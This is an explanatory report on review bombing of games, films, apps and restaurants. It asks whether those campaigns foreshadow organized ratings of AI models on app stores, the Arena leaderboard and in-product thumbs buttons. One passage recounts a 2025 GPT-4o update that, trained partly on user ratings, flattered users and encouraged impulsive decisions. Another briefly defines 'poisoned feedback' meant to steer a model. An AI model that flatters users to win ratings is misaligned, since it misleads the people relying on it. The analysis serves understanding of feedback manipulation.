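# Review bombing and coordinated rating campaigns as precedents for organized feedback to AI

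## What review bombing is, and where AI systems collect ratings

A review bomb is a surge of ratings that many people post on one item to move its score or to protest. Targets have included video games, films, books, mobile apps and restaurants. The term goes back at least to September 2008, when Ben Kuchera of the technology site Ars Technica used it to describe the angry reviews players were leaving for the game *Spore* on Amazon. Most review bombs are negative, but crowds have also flooded a page with top marks, for instance to protest the closing of a well-liked studio. In a counter-bombing, a second crowd responds to a review bomb with opposite ratings.

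Review bombing targets the review score, the single figure that a platform computes from many ratings, such as the mean number of stars or the percentage of positive reviews. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021), a study of the campaign against the game *The Last of Us Part II*, defines a review bomb more narrowly than this report does, as a surge coordinated by people who want to manipulate public opinion about the target. According to the study, their immediate aims are to lower the average and damage the target's reputation, and their larger hope is to attract press attention and reduce sales. This report's definition also includes participants who, as the study acknowledges, expect to persuade nobody and rate out of anger or because it seems the right thing to do.

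Companies that make AI systems now ask for ratings too, and some use those ratings to change the system. Unlike a bad rating of a film, a bad rating of a chatbot's answer may therefore help to change the product itself.

### Sincerity and coordination

Several other things look like a review bomb from outside, including fake reviews, which come from people who had no real experience of the item, took payment, or posed as someone else. American law uses a similar test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has a rule on consumer reviews that took full effect on 21 October 2024, and its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) reminds companies that breaking the rule can bring civil penalties. *What the FTC's final rule means for fake reviews*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that the relevant section forbids businesses to use, create or buy reviews that materially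 misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the experience was like. A stranger who gives one star to a restaurant in another country because they dislike its owner has written a fake review in the everyday sense, but this section is aimed at businesses.

A sock puppet is one of several accounts that the same person or organization secretly runs. In February 2020, one person used a batch of new email addresses to lower the user score of the game *Kunai* on the review site Metacritic from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day. This looked like a review bomb, but only one person was involved. Extortion differs in its purpose, which is to get money from a business by threatening it with bad ratings or offering to take them down. Ratings from unhappy customers can also follow the same timing as a campaign. If an update on Monday deletes people's saved work, a thousand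 one-star ratings may arrive by Wednesday without anyone having asked for them.

Most of these cases can be classified by whether the rating is sincere and whether it is coordinated. A sincere rating reports what the rater really thinks of the item or its maker. A coordinated rating is posted in answer to a shared call or plan, such as a forum thread or a video, by someone who probably would not have posted otherwise. A rating can be sincere, coordinated, both or neither.

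| | Coordinated | Not coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | Players who joined the 2008 campaign on Amazon because they disliked *Spore* and its copy protection | Buyers who marked down the game *Balan Wonderworld* at its launch because they found it poor |
| **Insincere** | A company's sock puppets, posing as customers and praising its product | Strangers who saw the news and left joke reviews of a New Jersey restaurant owned by a bombing suspect's family |

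A sincere rating can express more than an opinion about quality. Cantone and colleagues separate judgements of fact, such as whether a game runs well, from judgements of value, such as whether its publisher behaves decently. Someone who gives a game zero out of ten to protest a company's conduct may be sincere, so a filter for fakes is unlikely to catch the rating, even though it is a poor guide to whether the next buyer will enjoy the game. In the case they studied, checks for signs of fakery such as duplicated text and all-number usernames flagged fewer than 4% of the English-language reviews. The true share may be higher because well-made fakes can pass such checks, but the figure counts against the idea that review bombs consist mostly of fake reviews.

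Platforms' rules do not match these distinctions exactly. Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store* forbids fake reviews, reviews of the same item from several accounts, and reviews meant to manipulate the rating. It also forbids "political or social commentary" that is irrelevant to the item, which covers much sincere protest. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, has a similar category of "off-topic" review bombs.

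Coordination is the harder of the two to define because it comes in degrees. At one end, an organizer posts a link and a script. Further along, someone who has owned the game for a year reads a news story about the dispute and adds a rating. That person was not responding to a call for ratings, but would not have rated the game that week without the news coverage of the campaign.

### How far a surge moves a mean

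How much damage a surge does depends mostly on how many ratings were there before it. Suppose an item has N ratings with a mean of m, and k new ratings arrive, each of value r. The new mean is

(Nm + kr) / (N + k).

One-star ratings from a group of a given size lower an app's average more when the app has fewer existing ratings. If 10,000 people give one star to an app with 100,000 ratings averaging 4.5 stars, the mean falls to (450,000 + 10,000) / 110,000, or about 4.18. If they do the same to an app with 1,000 ratings and the same average, the mean falls to (4,500 + 10,000) / 11,000, or about 1.32. The new ratings make up one in eleven of the first app's total and ten in eleven of the second's.

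By the same formula, a campaign needs k = N(m − t) / (t − r) ratings to lower the mean from m to a target t. Lowering it from 4.5 to 4.0 with one-star ratings takes a sixth as many ratings as the app already has, or about 167 people for the small app and 16,667 for the large one.

Restoring a well-liked item's average takes many more ratings than lowering it. If the mean is 4.5, a one-star rating is 3.5 below it and a five-star rating is only 0.5 above it, so defenders need seven five-star ratings to cancel each one-star rating. If people already dislike an item, a five-star rating moves the mean more than a one-star rating does. The same arithmetic works for percentages if a positive review counts as 1 and a negative one as 0. An item with 100,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, falls to about 82% after 10,000 negative ones.

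App stores complicate this calculation, mainly by changing N. Google bases an app's displayed rating on current ratings rather than the lifetime mean, unless the app has very few ratings, and tells developers that the figure gives more weight to recent ratings. This reduces the effective N. If, to take an extreme case, only the latest thousand ratings counted, an app with 100,000 lifetime ratings would be as exposed as the small app above, though it would also recover sooner after the surge. Apple computes a separate rating for each territory, so an app with a large following worldwide can have a small one in a particular country.

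### App stores

An AI company that offers its chatbot as a phone app receives star ratings from the public, like any other developer. According to Apple's guide for developers, *Ratings, reviews, and responses*, the summary rating appears on the app's page and in search results, and good ratings make people more likely to find and download an app. A campaign of low ratings can therefore lose a company new users, but it changes the model behind the app only if someone at the company reads the reviews and decides to act on them.

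Apple tells its customers that only people who have downloaded an app through the App Store can rate it there. This is a light form of verified rating, in which a rating counts only if the platform can confirm that the rater bought or used the item. If the app is a free chatbot, a protester needs little more than an account and a minute to download it.

Developers can reset an app's summary rating when they release a new version, an unusual defence that removes a surge's effect on the stars. Apple advises them to do this sparingly because an app with few ratings may put people off. Another reason for restraint is that the number of ratings returns to zero, so the next few hundred people to rate the app decide its score. Written reviews survive the reset. Apple has also begun to place a short summary above them, which a language model writes from individual reviews. The summary is refreshed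 at least once a week for apps with enough reviews, so a wave of written complaints could also reach shoppers that way.

### Voting leaderboards

A voting leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The best known is Arena, which began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count towards the ranking. A campaigner must therefore wait for the disliked model to come up and then recognize it, whereas on a film site they could go straight to a film's page and give it a low rating.

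Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It assumes that each AI model has one underlying strength, and that the gap between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, write the relation on the scale of Elo points, familiar from chess. If one model has score x and its opponent has score y, the first wins a vote with probability

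1 / (1 + 10^((y − x)/400)).

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes between them. If one model leads by 100 points, it should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of those votes. To calculate a leaderboard, the site starts with the recorded votes and looks for the set of scores that would have made them most likely. It counts a tie as one win for each model.

Two features of the scores matter for campaigns. First, only the differences between scores affect predictions, since adding 50 points to every model would change none of them. A vote that helps one model therefore always hurts another. Second, the leading models' scores are so close that a small shift in how people vote can change their order. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its main text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. First place had 1,527 points, second place 1,520 and tenth place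 1,501. Under the formula, the leader would win about 51% of votes against the runner-up, and the tenth-place model would win about 46% against the leader.

The ranking is public, and companies care a good deal about their place on it. Min and colleagues note that a high place has promotional value. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI laboratory uses the site and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Companies also test unreleased models there under codenames, and Arena tells voters that their feedback can influence which of these models go forward.

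Under a policy published in May 2025, a company that wants to improve its models can ask LMArena for early access to data from the battles those models took part in (LMArena, 2025). Votes cast for a public ranking may therefore end up as training data. Under the same policy, the site lists a new model once it has about 3,000 votes, or sooner if its position is already clear. A newly listed model is therefore more like an app with few ratings than one with many.

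### In-product feedback

The remaining channel, in-product feedback, is the least visible. Inside an AI product, users give answers a thumbs up or down or choose between two answers. Only people who work for the company see the results, which don't produce a public score but can change the model itself.

Large AI companies explain in their help pages how they may use ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT users who have opted out of training can still rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar practice for its consumer products. The company keeps the rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. Users of Google's Gemini must sign in to rate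 an answer. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, trained reviewers look at the feedback, and Google uses it to develop its machine-learning technologies. In AI Studio, Google's site for developers, users occasionally see two answers side by side and choose one. Google's *Feedback* policy covers these votes as well as thumbs ratings. None of these pages specifies how much weight a single rating carries.

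Ratings change a model through preference training, which adjusts it to produce more of the answers people rated well and fewer of those they rated badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company gives the model a prompt and has it write responses. It then scores each response with a set of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The mix of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Instead of having people score each response by hand, developers commonly train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, often with the same Bradley–Terry formula that ranks models on Arena, and use its predictions as scores.

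In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, adding a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

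Nobody organized those ratings, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell how much effect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had on their own. But OpenAI did use ordinary users' ratings to train a model that a very large public then used, including people who had never rated a response. Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI first tested it on a small number of users, measured their thumbs ratings and preferences among other things, and released it because the results were good, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

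A thumbs-down on one answer may change a model's answers to other questions, for other people, rather than simply lowering an average. The size of the change depends on how much weight the company gives the rating and what the model generalizes from it. Someone could try to exploit this with poisoned feedback, which is ratings given to push a model toward a behaviour the rater has chosen in advance. Sincere users could also organize to give the same rating because they all dislike the same thing.

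How well the history of review bombing applies to organized feedback to AI depends on how much past campaigns relied on a public score. Review bombers can watch the score fall, journalists can report it, and defenders can see that the item needs them. A thumbs button gives none of these groups a score to see. But easily created accounts, a small number of earlier ratings and a minority that cares far more than everyone else could matter just as much when nobody outside the company sees a total. The evidence therefore needs to show which features of past campaigns depended on a visible score and which would also hold when ratings are used to train a model.

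## Campaigns against games, films, apps and restaurants

Some targets of rating campaigns have conceded within days, while others have conceded nothing to much larger campaigns. In every case below, the crowd could see the score it was moving. The score was seldom the only pressure on the target, so it matters what the crowd was asking for and what other problems the company had at the time.

### *Spore* and its copy protection

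Electronic Arts (EA) released *Spore*, a game about evolving a species, in September 2008. It came with SecuROM, an anti-piracy program that let a buyer activate the game on at most three computers. Such technology is called digital rights management (DRM).

News of the limit spread through blog posts such as Benenson's *Spore losing the DRM Fight* (2008), which appeared on 7 September and drew links from other blogs. When Kotaku published *Amazon Reviewers Do Not Take Kindly To Spore's DRM*, Amazon had just over 100 reviews of the game, nearly 90 of them one-star. Within days it had about 2,200, almost all negative. The reviews then disappeared, but Consumerist's *Amazon Pulls Negative Reviews Of 'Spore,' Then Reinstates Them* reported that they were back by the end of the day and that Amazon blamed a technical fault. Techdirt predicted in *Did Amazon Delete Spore Reviews?* (2008) that deleting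 the reviews would only make the protesters louder.

Defective by Design, a group that campaigns against DRM, gave a different account in its call to action *Spore and More*, saying that public pressure had forced Amazon to restore the reviews. The group asked readers to rate the game, tag its page and write to EA's chief executive, and urged them to keep their criticisms honest so that Amazon would have no excuse to remove them. The game already had 2,226 one-star reviews, so the group was helping to organize a protest that was well under way.

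EA apologized later that month and raised the limit from three computers to five. Three days after the apology, opponents of SecuROM filed a lawsuit seeking class-action status. *Spore SecuROM copy protection system draws lawsuit* (Milian, 2008) reported that the game had by then sold a million copies. It ranked fifth on Amazon's video-game chart while its rating there was one star. In December EA released a tool for freeing up used activations but kept the limit, according to ABC News' *EA Delivers Spore De-Authorization Tool, Keeps Activation Limit* (2008). Defective by Design had wanted EA to drop DRM and dismissed the September concession as the least the company could do.

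### *Helldivers 2* and the PlayStation account

*Helldivers 2* is a cooperative shooting game made by the studio Arrowhead and published by Sony in February 2024. Sony had planned from the start to require PC players to link a PlayStation Network (PSN) account, but technical problems at launch led Arrowhead's chief executive, Johan Pilestedt, to switch the requirement off. On Friday 3 May, Sony announced that the requirement would return on 6 May for new players and by 4 June for everyone else. PSN operated in only about 70 countries, and Steam had sold the game in many others, where players faced losing a game they had paid for and, in many cases, had played for hundreds of hours.

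A Steam review either recommends a game or doesn't. Steam converts the percentage of positive reviews into a label, such as "Very Positive" or "Mixed", and shows one label for all reviews and another for those from the last 30 days. Negative reviews of Helldivers 2 began within hours of Sony's announcement that players would have to link a PSN account. Video Games Chronicle's *PlayStation U-turns after Helldivers 2 Steam backlash, scraps mandatory PSN account linking* (2024) reported that 95% of new reviews were negative on Friday, 96% on Saturday and 98% on Sunday. American players joined in even though they could easily create a PSN account.

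Reports of the campaign name no single organizer, but Spitz, a community manager at the studio, helped direct it. According to Game World Observer's (2024) timeline of the dispute, Spitz at first laughed at the complaints, but after learning how many countries lacked PSN, told players on Discord that reviews and refund requests might make a difference and that angry posts there would not. GamesRadar+'s *Helldivers 2 Steam rating nosedives* quoted Spitz as saying that such action "gives us more pull in the discussions with Sony". Spitz was fired soon afterwards, according to PC Gamer's *An Arrowhead community manager was fired after all*.

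Over the weekend, the game also went off sale on Steam in 177 countries and territories, most of them without PSN. Steam began refunding people who had played far longer than its usual two-hour limit, including some who had played for more than 200 hours. It is not clear whether Valve or Sony made that decision.

Sony cancelled the requirement on 6 May, three days after announcing it. The company thanked players for their feedback and said it was "still learning what is best for PC players".

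#### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the negative reviews range from about 145,000 to more than 330,000, mostly because they were made at different times. VideoGamer's *Helldivers 2 reviews reach ‘Mostly Negative’ score following PSN controversy* used daily figures from SteamDB, which tracks Steam's public data. It reported 62,000 negative reviews on 3 May and 81,000 on 4 May, a total of 143,000. The 145,000 figure dates from about the end of that second day, and it stayed in circulation because GamesRadar+'s *Helldivers 2 fans commence "operation clean-up" on Steam reviews* repeated it after Sony's reversal. Game World Observer's figure of more than 330,000 covers three days. If both figures are right, Sunday alone brought nearly 190,000 negative reviews, more than the previous two days combined. Taylor-Hill's *Helldivers 2 Gets 200,000 Positive Reviews in One Day* gave a somewhat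 lower three-day figure of almost 300,000.

Other reports counted every negative review on the game's page, including those from before the dispute. Stevivor's *Helldivers 2 on PC pulled from sale in 177 countries* reported a SteamDB total of 215,000 when the game went off sale in 177 places. Tech4Gamers' *Helldivers 2 Has Accumulated 200K Positive Steam Reviews* found 49,814 negative reviews some time before the campaign. Subtracting these leaves about 165,000.

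VideoGamer published two figures for the highest running total of negative reviews. *Helldivers 2 community floods Steam with over 200,000 positive reviews* (2024) gives 389,000, while *Helldivers 2 is no longer the most negatively reviewed game* gives 369,000. The higher figure fits the other numbers better. On 6 May players changed 143,000 negative reviews to positive, which would have brought 389,000 down to 246,000. At about that time, VideoGamer reported that the game had 9,000 more negative reviews than *Call of Duty*, which had about 237,800, so its total was nearly 247,000. Subtracting roughly 50,000 older reviews from the 389,000 peak leaves about 339,000, so the best estimate for the campaign is a little over 330,000 negative reviews in three days.

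The negative reviews lowered the game's score about as much as simple arithmetic predicts. The game had roughly 325,000 reviews before the dispute, about 85% of them positive. Adding 330,000 negative ones brings the positive share down to about 42%, which Steam labels "Mixed". Only 14% of the reviews from the last 30 days were positive.

#### Repairing the score

After Sony backed down, players on the game's Reddit forum announced "Operation Clean Up" and asked everyone to change their reviews back. Steam received 207,000 positive reviews on 6 May, of which 143,000 were edits of negative ones and 64,000 were new. An edit raises a score more than a new review does, because it removes a negative review as well as adding a positive one. Within about a week of the first announcement, the overall score was above 70%.

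Many of the defenders in this counter-bombing had been attackers a day earlier. It worked because players could edit their reviews and watch the score recover. Changing a thumbs-down after an AI company has trained on it would not undo the training.

The players had also given up most of their leverage before all their demands were met. PC Gamer's *Helldivers 2 remains delisted in 177 countries and territories* reported that the sales ban remained after the account requirement was dropped, and Pilestedt promised to keep pressing for its removal. Sony lifted the restrictions only in June 2025, according to Push Square's *Sony Lifts Region Locks on Its PC Games* (2025). Push Square's *Helldivers 2 Pays Homage to Brutal Review Bombing Campaign with Free Cape* (2025) reported that Arrowhead gave all players a free cape that same month, with a pattern resembling the graph of negative reviews.

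### *Captain Marvel* on Rotten Tomatoes

The campaign against *Captain Marvel* began weeks before the film's release. Its star, Brie Larson, had criticized the dominance of white men among film critics and said she wanted a wider range of journalists to interview her. Opponents posted hostile videos on YouTube and went to the film's page on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects reviews from critics and the public. Visitors there could record whether they wanted to see a film before its release, and the share who wanted to see *Captain Marvel* fell to 27%, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *When ‘Captain Marvel’ became a target, the rules changed*.

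In *Hello, we're making some changes*, Rotten Tomatoes announced that from 25 February 2019 it would stop showing the "want to see" percentage and would close comments until a film came out. It said that people confused the percentage with the audience score, which appears only after release, and that some of the comments bordered on trolling. A spokeswoman told the Star-Advertiser that the site had been preparing the changes to the audience score for some time and made them sooner because of the attacks on *Captain Marvel*.

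On the day of release, 8 March, *Captain Marvel*'s Rotten Tomatoes page showed an audience score of 33% and more than 58,000 ratings. Observers pointed out that *Avengers: Infinity War* had collected fewer in almost a year. By the afternoon the count had dropped to 7,000, which looked like a mass deletion of hostile reviews. CinemaBlend's *Why Thousands Of Captain Marvel Reviews Were Purged From Rotten Tomatoes* reported the site's explanation that a bug had added pre-release votes to the count. Refinery29's *Between The Trolls & A Bug On The Site* (2019) quoted the site as saying that these included "want to see" votes. The figure of 58,000 therefore greatly overstates how many people rated the film that morning, but correcting it only raised the score from 33% to 35%.

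The score then rose quickly. Dark Horizons' *"Captain Marvel" Reviews Hit By Glitch* recorded 36% on 4,296 ratings and, two hours later, 52% on 31,495. After the weekend, CinemaBlend found 58% on more than 54,000. These totals imply that about 55% of the ratings added between the first and second counts were positive, and about 66% of those added between the second and third, assuming that the site was only adding new ratings and not also restoring some it had removed by mistake. The earliest raters were thus much more hostile than those who came later. Some of the later raters were fans defending the film, whether or not they had seen it.

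Fortune (2019) described a similar flood on the film database IMDb, where many voters gave the lowest possible mark and the average sank to 6.6 out of 10. CinemaScore, which polls cinema audiences on opening night, gave the film an A. Its respondents had all bought tickets and had not selected themselves by visiting a website, so the difference suggests that the online scores reflected who chose to vote. The audience score on Rotten Tomatoes stayed low after the opening weekend, and a more recent version of the site's *Captain Marvel* page shows 45% on more than 100,000 ratings. Nobody can tell from that figure how much of it comes from the campaign and how much from people who found the film dull.

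The film earned $456 million in its opening weekend, well above forecasts. The campaign had made no demand that the studio could meet, except perhaps to disown its star. Only Rotten Tomatoes changed its behaviour, and later in 2019 it went further with the changes announced in *We're introducing Verified Ratings and Reviews*.

### TikTok, Robinhood and DingTalk

The largest rating campaigns have been against free apps, which anyone with a phone can rate. In May 2020, YouTube and TikTok creators in India quarrelled, and supporters of the YouTuber CarryMinati began giving TikTok one star. The anger grew after a TikTok creator, Faizal Siddiqui, posted a clip that seemed to make light of acid attacks on women, and some reviewers also objected to the app because it was Chinese, as Gadgets 360 reported. Twitter hashtags such as BanTikTok and DeleteTikTok brought in more raters, according to ITPro's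 *Google Play Store removes 8M negative TikTok reviews*.

TikTok's rating on Google's Play Store fell from 4.5 stars to 1.2, and Google then deleted ratings over several days. Inc42's *TikTok's Rating Improve On Play Store* reported that the number of ratings fell from 28 million to 22 million. By 28 May, Google had removed more than eight million ratings and the score was back at 4.4 (Android Police, 2020). Google described the deletions as a correction for spam. The Business Standard's *Google deletes millions of negative TikTok reviews from Playstore*, citing the BBC, reported that Google had found critics using fake accounts to amplify the protest. It is unknown how many of the deleted ratings came from such accounts.

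A score also depends heavily on how the store computes it. After eight million one-star ratings were deleted, the displayed rating rose from 1.2 to 4.4. If it had been a plain mean of all 28 million ratings, it would have risen only to about 1.3, so it must have been based mainly on recent ratings, as Google says its ratings are. On Apple's store the rating fell only to 3.5.

Siddiqui apologized and TikTok removed the clip, but the company did not leave India, as users had demanded with hashtags. On 29 June the Indian government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, citing national security, two weeks after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on the border. The timing of the ban is not good evidence that the ratings campaign caused it.

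Robinhood, an American share-trading app, angered its own customers on 28 January 2021 when it stopped them from buying shares in GameStop and several other companies whose prices members of a Reddit forum had been driving up. According to 9to5Google, more than 100,000 negative reviews took its Play Store rating from above four stars to one. Google deleted roughly that many, and the rating recovered to about four. In Gizmodo's *Google Deletes 100,000 Negative Reviews of Robinhood App From Angry Users*, a Google spokesperson cited the company's rules against "coordinated or inorganic reviews". Gizmodo asked why reviews from people with an obvious reason to be angry counted as inorganic, and Google stopped replying.

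The reviewers came back, and Android Central's *Robinhood is back to a one-star rating* (2021) reported that the rating was 1.1 by 3 February and that this time Google had left it there. Google now said the reviews did not break its rules. Many of them complained about crashes, bugs and a confusing layout.

Google reached opposite decisions about two waves against the same app less than a week apart. It may have had unpublished evidence, such as signs that one person was using many accounts. But the burst of ratings was weak evidence of coordination, since Robinhood had blocked its customers from the same purchases on the same day.

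Robinhood began to allow purchases of GameStop shares again the day after it had stopped them, but probably not because of the ratings. The company said it had restricted trading because of capital rules and the deposits it owed to clearing houses, which settle trades. By the next morning it had raised about $1 billion from investors. It also faced a class-action lawsuit and calls for a hearing in Congress.

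The campaign against DingTalk had the least chance of success. DingTalk is a workplace app owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, and when the coronavirus closed China's schools in early 2020, teachers used it to hold lessons and set homework. Pupils heard a rumour that Apple would remove an app whose rating fell low enough. Tens of thousands of them gave it one star, and its rating on the Chinese App Store fell from 4.9 to 1.4. DingTalk responded with humorous videos in which its mascot begged the pupils for mercy. The app stayed in the store, and teachers continued to set homework. The pupils were wrong to think a low rating would get the app removed, and they couldn't switch to another because their schools had chosen it.

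### The Red Hen, and one-star extortion

On 22 June 2018 Stephanie Wilkinson, co-owner of the Red Hen, a small restaurant in Lexington, Virginia, asked the White House press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, to leave because of her work for President Trump. Sanders described the incident on Twitter the next day, and Trump attacked the restaurant there soon after. Thousands of people who had never eaten at the Red Hen reviewed it on Yelp, with Trump's supporters leaving one star and his opponents five. Unrelated restaurants with the same name, including one in Washington, D.C., also received abuse.

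Because both camps were posting, the average rating mostly reflected which camp was larger or more persistent. A thousand one-star and a thousand five-star ratings would average three stars, which suggests a mediocre restaurant even though hardly anyone had rated it mediocre. Yelp put a notice on the page saying that it was removing reviews prompted by the news rather than by a visit. Wilkinson stood by her decision. The restaurant closed for about ten days amid protests outside, then reopened, and she later wrote that business was good. A restaurant of that size draws its customers from its town and the surrounding region, so most of the angry raters had never been customers and could not take their business elsewhere.

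Small businesses are much more vulnerable to a few unexplained bad ratings, which has made extortion possible. In June 2026 Gain City, a chain of appliance shops in Singapore, noticed a rise in one-star Google reviews with no text. Two or three days later, strangers began messaging its showrooms on WhatsApp, offering to get the reviews removed and to take payment afterwards. Stomp's *Gain City flooded with negative 1-star Google reviews over 2 weeks* (2026) reported that five showrooms were affected, that some showrooms' ratings fell from 5 to 4.9, and that the company went to the police. Nobody has proved that the same people posted the reviews and sent the offers, though the timing made the company suspect it.

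A few ratings can cause such a drop. If Google rounds ratings to one decimal place, 13 one-star ratings would lower the displayed score of a showroom with 1,000 ratings, all five stars, from 5.0 to 4.9. The Singapore restaurant Ibid reported a similar scheme in November 2025 that involved about 11 reviews.

A protest gains from publicity because news coverage attracts more raters and lets the target know what the protesters want. An extortionist wants a private payment, and publicity makes the reviews easier for the platform to recognize and delete. Payment is also the one demand that any business can meet immediately. In-product feedback gives an outsider little leverage for extortion because it has no public score to damage, but the threat would still make sense on a voting leaderboard or in an app store.

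### What made targets yield

| Target | What the raters wanted | Other pressure on the target | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spore* | No copy protection | Lawsuit | Raised the limit from three computers to five |
| *Helldivers 2* | No compulsory account, and sales in every country | Refunds, lost markets, a sympathetic developer | Dropped the account rule in three days; restored sales after 13 months |
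| *Captain Marvel* | To punish the film and its star | None of note | Nothing |
| TikTok in India | A ban | Public anger over the acid-attack clip | Removed the clip |
| Robinhood | Freedom to buy GameStop | Lawsuit, politicians | Reopened purchases once it had more capital |
| DingTalk | An end to online homework | None | Posted humorous appeals |
| The Red Hen | To punish or reward the owner | Street protests, threats | Closed briefly, kept its position |

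Whether a company gives in seems to depend more on how much it relies on its score than on how far the score falls. TikTok and DingTalk both lost more than three stars and kept operating as before, while *Helldivers 2* still had a "Mixed" rating overall when Sony reversed its decision. PC Gamer's *Steam review bombing is gaming's most powerful method of protest* argues that Steam's labels carry unusual weight because they appear in words directly below a game's title, on the page where people decide whether to buy. Pupils whose schools require DingTalk have to use it whatever its rating.

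The press covered all of these campaigns, including those that achieved nothing, so coverage cannot explain why their results differed. It probably did more to recruit raters than to persuade companies. The attention also led platforms to intervene, which helped the targets.

Lost money explains Sony's reversal better than it explains anything else in the table. *Spore* and *Captain Marvel* sold well throughout, whereas each refund cost Sony a sale it had already made, and it could make no new ones in 177 countries and territories. Yet nobody has published the number of refunds, and the usual sales figure reveals little about the campaign's effect. Video Games Chronicle's *Helldivers 2 developer reveals ‘lowest point’ after PlayStation boss calls* notes that the game sold 12 million copies in its first 12 weeks, but those weeks ended at about the time the campaign began. Sony's own rule also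 closed those 177 markets, so the company would have lost those customers even if nobody had left a review.

The clearest pattern is that companies granted the demands that were easy to meet. This pattern appears even within single campaigns, where a company faced the same crowd and the same score but treated two demands differently. EA gave buyers two more activations but kept its copy protection. TikTok deleted a clip but stayed in India. Sony cancelled a rule that had not yet taken effect, which required little more than an announcement, but took over a year to put the game back on sale everywhere.

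Earlier campaigns on Steam broadly agree with this. In a 2017 survey, PCGamesN reported that Valve and the publisher Bethesda dropped a scheme for selling player-made modifications to *Skyrim* and refunded buyers after a wave of negative reviews in 2015. Bethesda brought paid modifications back in a different form two years later, and the negative reviews returned. Players also marked down Valve's *Dota 2* because they blamed it for the absence of *Half-Life 3*. Valve could not have satisfied them without making a new game, and the campaign did little beyond lowering the label on recent reviews by one step. *Helldivers 2* also had a smaller wave of negative reviews in 2026. Windows Central's *You had lightning in a bottle* (2026) linked that wave to a disliked update and the poor state of the game, complaints that Arrowhead could not settle by cancelling one announcement.

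One objection is that a demand may be called easy to grant only because the company granted it. Sony gave something up when it cancelled the PSN rule, which it had presented as a safety measure that would help it ban abusive players. The explanation is more convincing when one can judge in advance how hard a demand is to grant, as with *Half-Life 3*, than when one infers it from the result.

If the pattern holds, a campaign aimed at an AI company would be most likely to succeed if it made a specific demand that the company could meet quickly, such as restoring a withdrawn feature. Users would not need a thumbs button to make such a demand, and cancelled subscriptions could put pressure on the company as refunds did in the *Helldivers 2* case. Ratings used in training are different because they might change a model without anyone at the company deciding to concede. None of these cases tests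 that possibility.

### What case reports cannot show

People write about rating campaigns that are large, strange or successful. A campaign that draws forty one-star reviews and then fades leaves no news story, and usually no record that anyone organized it. Inverse called the *Helldivers 2* campaign unusual because it ended with a tangible win, but nobody has a list of all campaigns, so it isn't possible to calculate how rare such wins are.

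The public record could overstate how often campaigns succeed. Suppose 10 of 100 campaigns succeed, and journalists cover 8 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. A reader of the news would find 8 successes among 17 reported campaigns and conclude that nearly half succeed, rather than one in ten. The record could also understate the influence of review bombing, because a company that quietly drops a plan after remembering what happened to Sony leaves no campaign to report.

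Cause is even harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same dispute without the ratings. Sony might have reversed its decision because of the refunds and the closed markets alone. Spitz's remark that reviews gave the studio more influence is useful evidence, but Spitz worked for the developer and was speaking during the dispute. Sony has never said which pressure decided the matter. The Robinhood and TikTok campaigns show how easily ratings could be wrongly credited in a case with less documentation. What the raters had asked for eventually happened in both cases, but new capital better explains the outcome at Robinhood, and a border conflict better explains the ban on TikTok.

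## How platforms detect campaigns and adjust the score

A platform that notices a surge of ratings can delete them, keep them but leave them out of the score, give them less weight, or stop accepting new ones for a while. It can also decide in advance whose ratings count. Most of these defences depend on when ratings were posted or who posted them, and few depend on whether the raters are sincere, so a sincere protest can trigger the same response as a fraud.

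Steam has the best-documented procedure. Valve itself says that a game's label turns "Mixed" below 70% positive reviews and "Mostly Negative" below 40%. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested the full set of label boundaries against the labels of 3,264 games and found them at 95, 80, 70, 40 and 20%. Some labels also require a minimum number of reviews. The 40% boundary also affects sales through a game's visibility. According to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guide for developers, Steam is less likely to feature a game below that boundary, while differences above it don't affect how prominently the store's algorithms show the game.

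### Counting only buyers

Anyone who has played a game through Steam can review it, but since September 2016 only people who bought it there have counted towards the score. The rule excludes people who unlocked the game with a key, a code that developers can give away or sell through other shops. Valve (2016) introduced the rule not because of protesters but because some developers were using keys on extra accounts to praise their own games, and some organizations were selling positive reviews. For at least 160 games, Valve found that a substantially higher share of reviews were positive among key users than among Steam customers.

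Some of those gaps had innocent explanations, since people who help fund a game before release often get a key and tend to be enthusiastic. Valve said it was finding it increasingly hard to tell honest key reviews from planted ones, so it stopped counting any of them. The change moved about 14% of games to a different label, mostly because their scores had been close to a boundary. About 200 games with only one or two reviews lost their score.

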